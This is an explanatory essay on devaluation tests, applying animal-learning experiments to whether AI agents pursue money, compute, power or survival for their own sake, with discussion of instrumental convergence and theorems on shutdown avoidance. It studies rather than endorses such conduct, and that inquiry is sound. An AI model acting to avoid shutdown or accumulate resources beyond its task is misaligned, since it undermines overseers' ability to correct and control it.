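# Why devaluation tests struggle to show whether an agent wants power, money, compute or survival for its own sake

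## Terminal goals, instrumental goals and the devaluation test

A devaluation test is a procedure for finding out why an agent (a rat, a person, a piece of software) pursues something. The experimenter picks a goal that the thing might serve, then either makes that goal worthless or stops the thing from helping to reach it, and sees whether the agent keeps pursuing the thing. Psychologists developed the method around 1980 with rats that pressed levers for food, and researchers still use it to study animal learning. The same question arises about people who keep earning long after they have enough to live on, and about AI systems, which may gather money, computing power ("compute") or access rights, or act to avoid shutdown. Do they want these things for their own sake, or for what the things let them do? A devaluation test can answer this fairly well for something with one use, but it is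 harder to answer for money, power, compute and survival because they have so many uses.

### Two reasons to want a key

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps bring about something else the agent wants. Suppose two people are searching a drawer for the key to a wine cellar. One wants a bottle of wine, while the other collects old keys and has no interest in the cellar. The key is an instrumental goal for the drinker and a terminal goal for the collector. An onlooker could watch them all afternoon without learning which was which, because both empty the drawer and both would pay a locksmith for a tip.

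The drinker and the collector behave differently once they learn that a flood has ruined the wine. The drinker stops searching the drawer, while the collector keeps looking. Because the two kinds of goal differ in what the agent would do if circumstances changed, ordinary observation seldom distinguishes them, and an experimenter has to change the circumstances. Someone who likes both a drink and old brass has a mix of the two goals, and would keep searching after the flood but with less energy.

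The *candidate end* is the goal that a tester suspects a pursuit serves, which here is the wine. In animal experiments, it is nearly always food.

### The test in animal research

Adams and Dickinson (1981) first reported the effect in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also ate a second kind that arrived whatever they did, on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation with the earned food in the second. Adams and Dickinson then used illness to give one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe injections of lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. In a final session, the rats had the lever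 but got no food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

Each part of the design rules out a simpler explanation for that fall in lever pressing. Experimenters keep the lever away from the rat while they pair food with illness, because a rat that got sick after pressing might learn to avoid the lever itself. For example, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) retracted both levers for this phase in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*.

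Researchers give no food in the final session because food would teach the rat something new. If the rat pressed, got a pellet it now found disgusting and then pressed less, it would be learning from that pellet. Without pellets, the illness can affect pressing only if the rat combines what it learned at the lever (pressing brings this food) with what it learned elsewhere (this food is now bad). But any rat slows down when pressing stops producing food, so a low count of presses means little by itself, and researchers have to compare the groups.

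The second food makes that comparison fair. Injections and nausea could make a rat less active in general, but in the 1981 experiments both groups acquired an aversion, and they differed only in which food they were averse to. Adams and Dickinson also checked, when the rats later relearned the response, that the two aversions were about equally strong. Otherwise the groups might have differed because the treatment affected the experimental rats more.

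The rat also has to learn that the food has lost its worth, and a single bout of illness may not be enough. In several earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar solution kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. Robert Rescorla, however, found that responding fell without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the distance between action and food explained the conflict, so they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned them sugar solution, eight rats got the lithium injection at once and eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats injected at once did less of the second action, which had led straight to the sugar,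 but as much of the first action as the other group. In a follow-up experiment, the first action fell too once the rats had tasted the sugar again. The groups were small, but the finding matters for testing the pursuit of money or power, because these are usually several steps away from whatever they are for.

Letting an animal eat its fill is a gentler way to devalue a food. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, Kendig, Cheung and colleagues (2016) trained 28 rats to press two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. They excluded two rats from the test results because they heavily favored the pellet lever. Before each test, a rat had free access to one of the two foods for an hour. Rats given pellets ate 8.58 grams on average, equal to about 190 rewards, compared with 30 in a training session. The rats then had access to both levers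 for five minutes, but neither lever delivered anything. In the room where they had trained, they pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in a hundred such experiments). Using two levers makes each rat its own control, because a full stomach should reduce pressing on both levers, while boredom with pellets should reduce it only on the pellet lever.

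When Kendig and colleagues ran the same test in a room where the rats had earlier eaten Oreos, Pringles and jelly sweets, the difference between the levers disappeared. They attributed this to habit, in which familiar surroundings trigger a response regardless of what the food is now worth. Long practice can have the same effect. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found that mice with two days on the final training schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, while mice with seven days did not.

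### Spoiling the end or cutting the link

The flood that ruined the wine made the end worthless. The drinker would also have lost interest in the key if somebody had changed the lock. In that case the wine is as good as ever and the key no longer leads to it. A simple formula keeps the two manipulations apart:

V = T + p × E

V is how strongly the agent wants the thing, T is the part of V that comes from wanting the thing for its own sake, E is the value of the candidate end, and p is how much the thing raises the chance of reaching that end. Suppose T is 1, p is 0.8 and E is 10, so that V is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. The flood sets E to zero, and the new lock sets p to zero. Either one lowers V to 1, which is how much the drinker wants the key for its own sake. The pure collector wants the key only for its own sake, so V equals T and neither event changes it.

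Animal researchers use both manipulations, and Manusky and colleagues call devaluation and omission the two gold-standard tests. In their omission test, the reward arrived by itself every 20 seconds and each press restarted the clock, so a mouse that pressed got less of the food it still wanted. This reverses the link between pressing and food rather than just cutting it. The briefly trained mice cut back on pressing, while the mice with longer training pressed more and collected fewer rewards.

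A milder version leaves the lever working but also provides free food. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, did this for three days with rats that had learned to press five times for a reward. The rats received one free reward in each pause between trials, so half of their food no longer depended on pressing. Rats that worked for pellets had pressed less after eating their fill of them, but neither the free food nor an aversion created with illness changed their pressing. Taken alone, the satiety test would suggest that these rats pressed for the sake of the pellets, while either of the other two tests would suggest the opposite. The paper doesn't explain the inconsistency. It may partly reflect the fact that five presses still earned a pellet throughout the free-food phase, so a rat that wanted more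 pellets had good reason to keep pressing. Adding free food is therefore a poor substitute for stopping the lever from delivering food.

The two manipulations also differ in which routes and ends they cover. Spoiling an end removes the reason to take any route to it, including routes the tester never thought of. If the cellar key also opens a side gate that leads to the wine, the flood removes the reason to use the gate too. But the drinker may still want the key to get the cheese on the next shelf. Changing the lock stops the key from reaching either the wine or the cheese through that door, but the key still opens the side gate. The drinker also remains thirsty and looks for another way in, and may keep the old key in case somebody puts the old lock back. Tests that offer AI agents useless keys are like changing the lock.

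### When a means has one use

To apply the test to a resource, the tester names a candidate end, removes the resource's usefulness for that end by either method, and checks whether the agent then pursues the resource less. A drop is a sign that the agent wanted the resource at least partly as an instrumental goal.

Experiments with monkeys come close to this, because the monkeys reach for objects that matter only for the food beneath them. In *Mediodorsal thalamus is required for discrete phases of goal-directed behavior in macaques*, Wicker, Turchi and colleagues (2018) showed four macaques 40 pairs of junk objects, with food under one object in each pair and nothing under the other. Twenty of the food-covering objects always hid a fruit snack, and the other twenty always hid half a peanut. The monkeys trained until they chose correctly at least 90% of the time over five days. Each monkey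 then made 20 choices between fruit-snack objects and peanut objects, once on an ordinary day and once after eating one of the foods until it would take no more.

Here the monkeys did receive the food under the object they picked, so Wicker and colleagues guarded against new learning differently from the rat experimenters. They presented each object only once per session, which meant that a disappointing peanut under one object could not teach the monkey to avoid that object later in the session.

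Their score measures how much less often a monkey picks a food's objects after eating its fill of that food. They add the drops for both foods and divide by the number of those objects the monkey picks on ordinary days. If a monkey normally picks 11 fruit-snack objects and 9 peanut objects, but picks only 2 fruit-snack objects when full of fruit snacks and 3 peanut objects when full of peanuts, the score is (9 + 6) / 20 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the monkey stopped picking the sated food's objects altogether, and 0 means no change. Two of the monkeys scored 0.73 and 0.85 under control conditions.

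The inference works because each object was a *single-use means*, a means that serves only one end. Being full of peanuts gave the monkeys a reason to avoid the peanut objects in particular if they wanted only the food, but not if they were fond of the objects themselves. The fall was less than 1, but this is weak evidence of any fondness for the objects, since a full monkey may still accept the odd peanut and monkeys make mistakes.

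Unchanged choices would have suggested that the monkeys valued the objects for their own sake, provided the experimenters could rule out a few other causes. The same study shows one such cause. In some sessions Wicker and colleagues injected a drug that silenced the mediodorsal thalamus, a region deep in the brain with connections to the areas that weigh up rewards. The monkeys then shifted much less from the sated food's objects. Yet when the experimenters laid out the two foods with no objects over them, the same animals avoided the sated food as usual. They wanted that food less, but this had much less effect on which objects they chose. Somebody who looked only at the object choices might have concluded that the drug made the monkeys value the objects themselves.

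When a means serves only one end, a tester needs to check only that the end has lost its value or the means no longer leads to it, that the agent has registered this, and that the agent isn't acting out of habit. If all of this holds and the agent still pursues the means, the tester can reasonably conclude that it is a terminal goal, because the agent has no other use for it.

Now suppose the drawer holds cash. The drinker has been saving for a case of a particular wine, and keeps saving after the vineyard burns down. The drinker may love money, but also has to pay for rent, a daughter's school trip and upcoming dental work. A tester who knew only about the wine has removed one use of the cash and left the others in place. Because money has so many uses, continued saving shows little about whether the drinker wants it for its own sake.

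## What makes a resource useful for almost any end

The drinker's rent, school trip and dental work are *rival ends*, meaning ends the same resource would serve besides the candidate end, whether or not the tester knows about them. Philosophers have remarked for centuries on how many ends money and power serve, and AI researchers have used the idea to predict machine behavior. Critics have found serious gaps in those predictions, but the problem for devaluation tests depends only on a much weaker claim, which the critics mostly accept.

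### One end, most ends, every end

In the formula V = T + p × E, p is how much a thing raises the agent's chance of reaching the candidate end. Its value depends on the end, so a cellar key has a high p for getting wine and a p of zero for paying the dentist. A resource is *convergently useful* if its p is above zero for most of the ends the agent might have. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims about convergent usefulness need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One account is raising the chance of success, which suits ends that the agent either reaches or misses. For ends that can be achieved in different amounts, such as collecting stamps, p measures how much more the agent can expect to achieve with the resource.

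Whether a resource is convergently useful depends on the agent, its circumstances and the range of ends under consideration. Banknotes are useless to a castaway, and a book of chess openings is convergently useful among chess players but not among cooks. The ends an agent "might have" are those that someone who knows what sort of agent it is would take seriously, which are far fewer than all the ends anyone could write down. Much of the dispute about AI depends on which of these two sets of ends is considered.

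"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is critical of the idea, presents it as the claim that power, resources and self-preservation help with any goal. That version is easy to refute, since a monk who has vowed to own nothing would break that vow by getting rich. Such exceptions are little help to a tester, though. Unless the agent under test is one of them, it will probably have some other end for which money is useful.

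An agent won't necessarily pursue a resource just because it is useful for almost any end. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow admits that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but says he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Whether an agent pursues a resource depends on how useful it would be, what it would take to get, the chance of success and what else the agent could be doing.

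### Hobbes, Rawls, Omohundro and Bostrom

Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power in *Leviathan* (1651) as the present means to obtain some future apparent good, which makes power useful for any good. He thought that everyone has a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death, because people can't be sure of keeping the means to live well unless they acquire more. Someone who never stops accumulating power may therefore not want it for its own sake.

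In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it or their own idea of a good life. To choose, they must know what they would want more of, so Rawls listed *primary goods*, which a rational person wants whatever else that person wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. A tester who watches a stranger save money doesn't know the stranger's ends either, but can be fairly sure that money would help with them.

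In a 2008 conference talk, posted on the website Self-Aware Systems as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would develop something like drives, and that even a chess robot could do harm. He explained the example in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). The robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it will adopt the subgoal of getting more of both. He put the argument most briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more resources.

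The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their ends, mainly by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

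### How each resource earns its usefulness

Money can help with any end for which someone sells a useful good or service, and the seller doesn't have to know or care what that end is. The drinker's savings would buy wine, dental work or a share in an animal sanctuary, but not an end that rules out payment, such as having a friend's affection without buying it. Omohundro's robot can hire a tutor, but if it wants to beat an opponent fairly, it can't pay the opponent to lose.

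With more compute, a program can look further ahead, compare more plans or run more copies of itself, which helps with tasks as different as chess, drug design and tax fraud. It doesn't help a program whose only aim is to use as little electricity as possible. Even though compute is useful in general, it may not be worth getting for a particular task. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would only delay the milk.

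Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes power as the ability to influence how probable various outcomes are. Someone who controls a city's budget can build a library, a stadium or neither, so that control is useful under almost any view of what the city needs. Money and compute are sources of power in this sense. But Tarsney points out that pursuing power can rule out a quiet, carefree private life, so someone who wants that life has reason to turn down control of the budget. Gallow adds that choosing takes longer when there are more options, and that having more options than other people can make those people resentful.

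Survival is useful because an agent has to exist to act. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal lies in the future can often help advance that goal later if it survives. Tarsney points out that a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and has other options too. The clearest exception, which Gallow mentions, is an agent whose only goal is to die. Another is a replaceable agent. Bostrom notes that software able to make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. If an AI system wants a bridge built and an identical system will finish the job, the first system's survival makes no difference to whether the bridge gets built.

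Survival also shows that a resource can be useful for almost any end and still be valued for its own sake. Bostrom writes that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival.

### A robot in a hallway

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a choice of action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest total reward when each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

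The running example can be pictured as a robot in a hallway with a room on either side. The robot can go left, go right or switch itself off, and it can't undo the choice. Each room has an entrance, a desk and a window, which makes eight states including the hallway and the off state. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay at the desk, stay at the window or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay at the desk, but if it goes to the window, it has to return to the desk on the next step.

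Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent that starts there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s onward, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the robot has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

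Suppose every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off receives the off state's reward forever, which averages 1/2. A robot at the right-hand desk can pick whichever of the two spots has the higher reward and stay there, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. At the left-hand desk, a robot that prefers the window can be there only every other step, so with γ = 1/2 its power is about 0.61. None of these reward functions rewards power itself. The right-hand desk scores highest because the robot can do more from there, whatever its goal.

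These scores depend on which reward functions go into the average. If you were certain that the robot wanted only to be off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by using a symmetry. If you swap the labels of the two rooms, so that left desk becomes right desk and so on, everything the robot could do on the left matches something it can do on the right, where it can also stay at the window. They say that the right-hand options *contain a copy* of the left-hand ones. So every reward function that makes going left strictly better has a partner, with the same rewards but the labels swapped, that makes going right strictly better.

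Turner and colleagues prove that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favor going right as favor going left. "Most" therefore refers to ways of rearranging rewards, not to the AI systems that anybody is likely to build.

For example, give one state a reward of 1 and the other seven a reward of 0, and suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are eight shuffles. One puts the reward on the off state, so switching off is best. Two put it at the left-hand desk or window, and two at the right-hand desk or window. The remaining three put it in the hallway or an entrance, which the robot soon leaves for good, so they make no difference in the long run. Going left and going right are each best in two shuffles, and the theorem allows such a tie, but staying on is best in four shuffles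 and switching off in only one.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, made the result for shutdown more precise. In the same example, for any reward function, at least three-quarters of the shuffles make it optimal in the long run to avoid the off state. Shutting down is the only optimal choice when the off state has a higher reward than each of the three other places where the robot can stay put, which happens in at most one shuffle in four. With more places to stay, a larger share of shuffles favors avoiding shutdown. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

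The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent knows exactly what state it is in, and real agents seldom choose optimally or see everything. The theorems also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The case that money is useful for almost any end therefore rests on ordinary facts about what people will sell.

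### What the critics dispute

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

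Devaluation tests are hard to interpret if Goal Realization holds for the ends the agent might plausibly have, and Thorstad accepts that it does for money. The drinker can keep saving for the dentist even if unwilling to rob a bank.

Several of his other objections also leave the problem with devaluation tests unsolved. He complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although designers choose goals with some care, and that the theorems often concern agents without much moral understanding. Both points matter a great deal to whether an AI system would seize power. But a well-designed, decent AI system also has uses for a budget, and may well have more of them than the stock example of a machine that wants only paperclips, because it has more duties. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly argues that humans and other evolved agents have no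 single overriding goal, and that truly intelligent AI agents would have to be as flexible. If so, testing them will be harder, since a resource could serve many of an agent's goals at once.

Thorstad's objection to counting goals affects devaluation tests. He imagines designers replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander through but never leave. By the theorem's count, most reward functions would favor entering Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might realize that these states are all much the same and value them accordingly, but then the number of states was never a good guide to whether agents avoid shutdown either. He makes a similar point about shuffling the values assigned to outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a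 robber, but he couldn't easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

When an agent keeps gathering money after a devaluation, the tester wants to know how likely the agent is to have a rival end. The theorems can't supply that probability, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. The tester has to learn what the particular agent was built or raised to do, what other tasks it has, and what it has spent money on before. This is easy with people, because nearly everyone has bills. For a small program that has only ever run in one maze, the list of rival ends may be short enough to check one by one, and a battery in that maze may serve little more than one end.

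Gallow's argument also depends on which ends count. He assumes that we know nothing about what Sia wants, and models this by giving every possible course of events a random value, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. He finds no general bias toward survival or resources, but he does find biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose one of four other prizes tomorrow. If its desires are random, today's prize is its favorite only one time in five, so Sia waits with a probability of 4/5.

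However, an agent may have to risk its survival to get more choices. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but otherwise leads to the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to play than to take the safe option. This sounds absurd because few people, if any, want above all to survive exactly three rounds of roulette, yet Gallow's method gives that desire the same weight as any other. The method suits his purpose, which is to challenge the claim that we can predict what an agent will do while knowing nothing about its ends. But a tester usually knows something about those ends, and nearly every end that anyone would suspect in a rat, an office worker or a coding assistant is easier to reach if the agent still exists. Gallow himself finds it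 plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be valuable to have.

His remark about becoming a billionaire is more useful to a tester. Other ends the resource could serve explain why an agent keeps pursuing it only if they justify what the agent gives up. Some vague future use is enough to explain why a person picks up a coin from the pavement, but not why the same person gives up a marriage for slightly more money.

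Tarsney partly defends the idea that agents tend to seek power. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything the alternative would, and more. If the option widens what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He suggests that money, energy and compute might do this, though he concedes that this takes some idealization.

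Most real choices close some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney shows that in such cases it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. The other option lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the other two should take the first option, because the second leaves a 1/5 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else should take the second option, because it gives a 3/5 chance of that outcome instead of 1/2.

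A tester can often avoid this difficulty, because the relevant comparison is between having the resource and not having it. An agent that gives up nothing to hold a resource can still do whatever it could have done without it. Money kept in a drawer, for example, rules out very few options.

Gallow also objects that if "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then power is useful by definition, which he thinks makes it uninteresting to claim that power is useful. This definition also creates a problem for testers. Changing the lock on the wine cellar leaves the drinker with a useless key, but a tester can't leave an agent with useless power in this sense, because an ability that achieves nothing is not power. The tester has to use something the agent can keep after it stops having any effect, such as a job title, a password or a seat on a committee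 that no longer decides anything.

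## Why removing one use leaves the resource useful

The drinker who keeps saving after the vineyard burns down is one case of a problem that affects devaluation tests on any convergently useful resource. The argument has four premises:

1. The resource serves many ends.
2. The test removes its usefulness for one of them, the candidate end.
3. The agent has at least one of the other ends, or may come to have one.
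4. The agent pursues the resource whenever its remaining value is greater than the cost of getting it.

It follows that the agent can keep pursuing the resource after the test even if it wants the resource only as a means.

This argument shows only that an ordinary saver can keep saving after money loses one of its uses. A miser with dental bills also fits all four premises and keeps saving. Because the two behave the same way, a tester who wants to treat continued saving as proof of a terminal goal has to show that one of the premises is false of this particular agent.

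The formula V = T + p × E had room for only one end. With several, it becomes

V = T + p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + pₙEₙ

where each E is the value of an end and each p is how much the resource helps with it. The test removes p₁E₁. For a cellar key there is nothing else after T, so whatever pursuit remains comes from T. For money, what remains is T plus all the other terms, and a tester who sees only that some pursuit remains can't tell how much of it is T.

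Adding up the value of every use overstates the drop a tester would see, because uses compete. A dollar spent on wine can't also pay the dentist, so an extra dollar is worth only as much as its best use. If wine is worth 10 to the drinker and dental work 9, then once the fire rules out wine, the dollar's value falls from 10 to 9. Adding the two values would give a fall from 19 to 9.

### Counting what is left

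Suppose a tester can think of eleven outcomes that an agent might like best, but has no idea which. Ten of them need money, so the chance that the agent's favorite needs money is 10/11, or 90.9%. The tester then completely spoils one of those ten, so that the agent couldn't like it best. Nine of the remaining ten outcomes need money, so the chance falls by less than one percentage point, to 9/10, or 90%.

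If the key's only use is to get the wine, there are two possible outcomes, one that needs the key and one that doesn't. The chance that the agent's favorite outcome needs the key is 1/2 at first and 0 once the tester spoils the wine.

If n outcomes need the resource and one doesn't, spoiling one of the n lowers the chance from n/(n + 1) to (n − 1)/n, a fall of 1/(n(n + 1)). The fall is 1/2 for one use, 1/6 for two, 1/110 for ten and 1/10,100 for a hundred. So adding a second use makes the test's effect two-thirds smaller, and as more uses are added the effect shrinks roughly as 1/n².

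The result differs slightly if the tester changes the lock instead of spoiling the wine. The agent may still like that outcome best and reach it some other way, but money no longer helps. Nine of the eleven outcomes now need money, so the chance falls to 9/11, or 81.8%. This is a bigger fall, but still too small to expect the agent to stop earning.

All this assumes that the eleven outcomes are equally likely to be the favorite, and a similar way of counting caused problems for the power-seeking theorems. Testers choose a candidate end because it looks like the main reason for the pursuit. Suppose the candidate end has a 90% chance of being the agent's favorite, the other nine outcomes that need money share 5%, and the one that doesn't need money has the remaining 5%. Spoiling the candidate end then lowers the chance that the favorite needs money from 95% to 50%. A good guess about the candidate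 end makes the test much more informative, but there is still an even chance that the agent has a use for the money.

### Whether the resource has other uses here

Money generally has many uses, but the money in a particular test may not. A card that works only in the company canteen has only one use, or nearly so, and the same is true of compute that the server releases for only one job. In such cases the first premise is false, and the test works as it does for a key. A tester can often check this in the payment rules or the server's settings.

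It is harder to be sure that the test removes exactly one use. A tester may accidentally remove several. If the drinker also wanted the wine to impress a father-in-law, the fire spoils that plan too. More often the tester removes less than intended, because what looks like one goal is several. Someone who asks for a research budget to write a report may also want to please the boss, learn the subject and have something to show at the next job interview. Cancelling the report leaves the other three reasons for wanting the budget.

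### An agent with only its assigned goal

The easiest premise to attack is that the agent has other ends. A software agent may care only about its assigned task. If an agent wants only to sort a company's invoices, compute has just one use for it, even if others could do much more with it. If someone then deletes the invoices, the agent has no reason to keep its servers.

That is correct, but a tester can't assume that the program is like this. A program that wants nothing except its assigned goal doesn't want compute for its own sake, so anyone who is sure of this doesn't need a test. The test is worth running only if the tester thinks the program may have picked up an unassigned desire for compute itself, and is also confident that it picked up no other unassigned goal that compute would serve. It is odd to believe both, because whatever went wrong in training to produce a desire for compute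 could presumably have produced one of the many other goals that compute serves.

Even if nothing went wrong in training, the program may have more than one duty. If it also answers questions from staff, extra compute might still help with that after the invoices are gone.

An agent may also have reason to keep a resource for goals it doesn't have yet, just as a plumber keeps the wrenches after finishing a job because the next one may need them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's task will need the resource, and doing that task well is worth 10 units of value. Keeping the resource overnight is then worth 3 units, so the agent has reason to keep it even if that means losing 1 unit of value elsewhere.

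But future ends give an agent a reason to keep pursuing a resource only if it now wants to do well at whatever it has to do later. Most people want that, including the plumber, who already cares about tomorrow's jobs. A program that cares only about invoices might know that its owners will give it different work tomorrow and still see no reason to prepare, because it places no value on that work now. A tester would have to find out whether a given AI agent wants to do well at later tasks. An agent whose job consists of one task after another is more likely to want this than an agent built for a single task.

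### Ends too weak to matter

One possible objection is that the agent does have other ends, but they are too weak to explain anything. Suppose the assigned goal has a weight of 0.90 in what the agent wants, and all its other ends together have a weight of 0.10. For simplicity, assume the agent achieves all of them with the resource and none without it. Getting the resource has a downside of 0.02 on the same scale.

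Before the test, the net value of getting the resource is 0.90 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.98. After the tester makes the assigned goal worthless, it is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The net value has fallen by about 92%, but it is still above zero. If the test offers a choice between taking the resource and leaving it, the agent takes it both times, and the tester records no change.

So the other ends can be weak compared with the assigned goal and still lead the agent to take the resource, as long as they are worth more than the effort of getting it. In many tests that effort is very small, such as a few clicks, a short walk or a line of code. If the effort were 0.15 instead, the agent would take the resource before the test, at a net value of 0.85, and leave it afterward, at −0.05.

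This suggests a better test, in which the tester varies the price to find the most the agent will pay. In the example, that maximum falls from 1.00 to 0.10 after devaluation, which shows that nine-tenths of the agent's interest in the resource came from its assigned goal. The yes-or-no choice didn't reveal this. But the price test can't show where the last tenth comes from. An agent that wants the resource for its own sake with a strength of 0.10, and has no other ends, would also pay up to 1.00 before devaluation and 0.10 after.

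The test may also free up time to seek the resource for other uses. An employee whose project has just been canceled has a free afternoon, so applying for a bigger budget no longer takes time away from anything important. Uses for the money that weren't worth the effort last week may be worth it now, so removing the main goal can make the employee more likely to pursue minor ones.

Real agents don't follow the rule in the fourth premise exactly. They overlook easy opportunities and turn down worthwhile ones on principle, and well-practiced mice keep pressing for food they have had enough of. The argument depends only on agents often taking things that are worth more to them than what they give up to get them, which is hard to deny.

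### Lamps that buy grain or water

Psychologists have studied something very similar, which they call a *generalized reinforcer*. A *reinforcer* is a consequence that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did, as grain does for a hungry pigeon. A *conditioned reinforcer* starts out neutral and gains this effect through its connection with another reinforcer, such as a light that comes on before grain arrives. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described generalized reinforcers, which are connected with two or more other reinforcers. Money is the usual example, and he included other people's attention and approval.

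Skinner expected generalized reinforcers to be stronger and more durable than specific ones, because an animal that isn't hungry may well be thirsty. If he was right, a generalized reinforcer should keep much of its effect when an experimenter devalues one of the rewards it leads to.

For decades, hardly anybody tested this properly in animals. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe let chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. They generally took the chips that bought what they had gone without for the previous 16 hours. The preference was stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without one and filled up on the other just before the test. Each chip had only one use, and the chimpanzees treated it much as the macaques treated objects with food underneath. Wolfe didn't test how they would treat a chip that bought both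 water and peanuts.

In *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) used small lamps on two facing walls of a chamber as tokens. A pigeon pecked one key to light a lamp and another to start an exchange period, then turned the lamps off one peck at a time. Each green lamp was exchanged for three seconds at a grain hopper on one wall, each red lamp for 0.8 milliliters of water at the other, and each white lamp for either.

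Neither this experiment nor its successors filled the pigeons up just before a session, as Kendig and colleagues did with their rats. DeFulio and colleagues devalued food more gently. For some months, six pigeons could eat as much grain as they liked in their home cages but got nearly all their water in the chamber, so grain in the chamber was worth little to them and water was worth a lot.

The pigeons kept earning white tokens and spent 92% of them on water (between 76% and 99%, depending on the bird). When only the food wall gave out tokens, the birds could earn either a green or a white one with a single peck, and overall they earned about two white tokens for every green one. They then walked across the chamber to spend the white ones on water. A tester who thought white tokens were for getting grain might provide free grain, see the thirsty birds go on pecking, and conclude that pigeons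 just like white lamps.

The pigeons earned fewer of the green, food-only tokens, but two of the six still earned them regularly despite the free grain at home. Those two weren't necessarily full, and DeFulio and colleagues point out that pigeons' appetites for food and water tend to rise and fall together.

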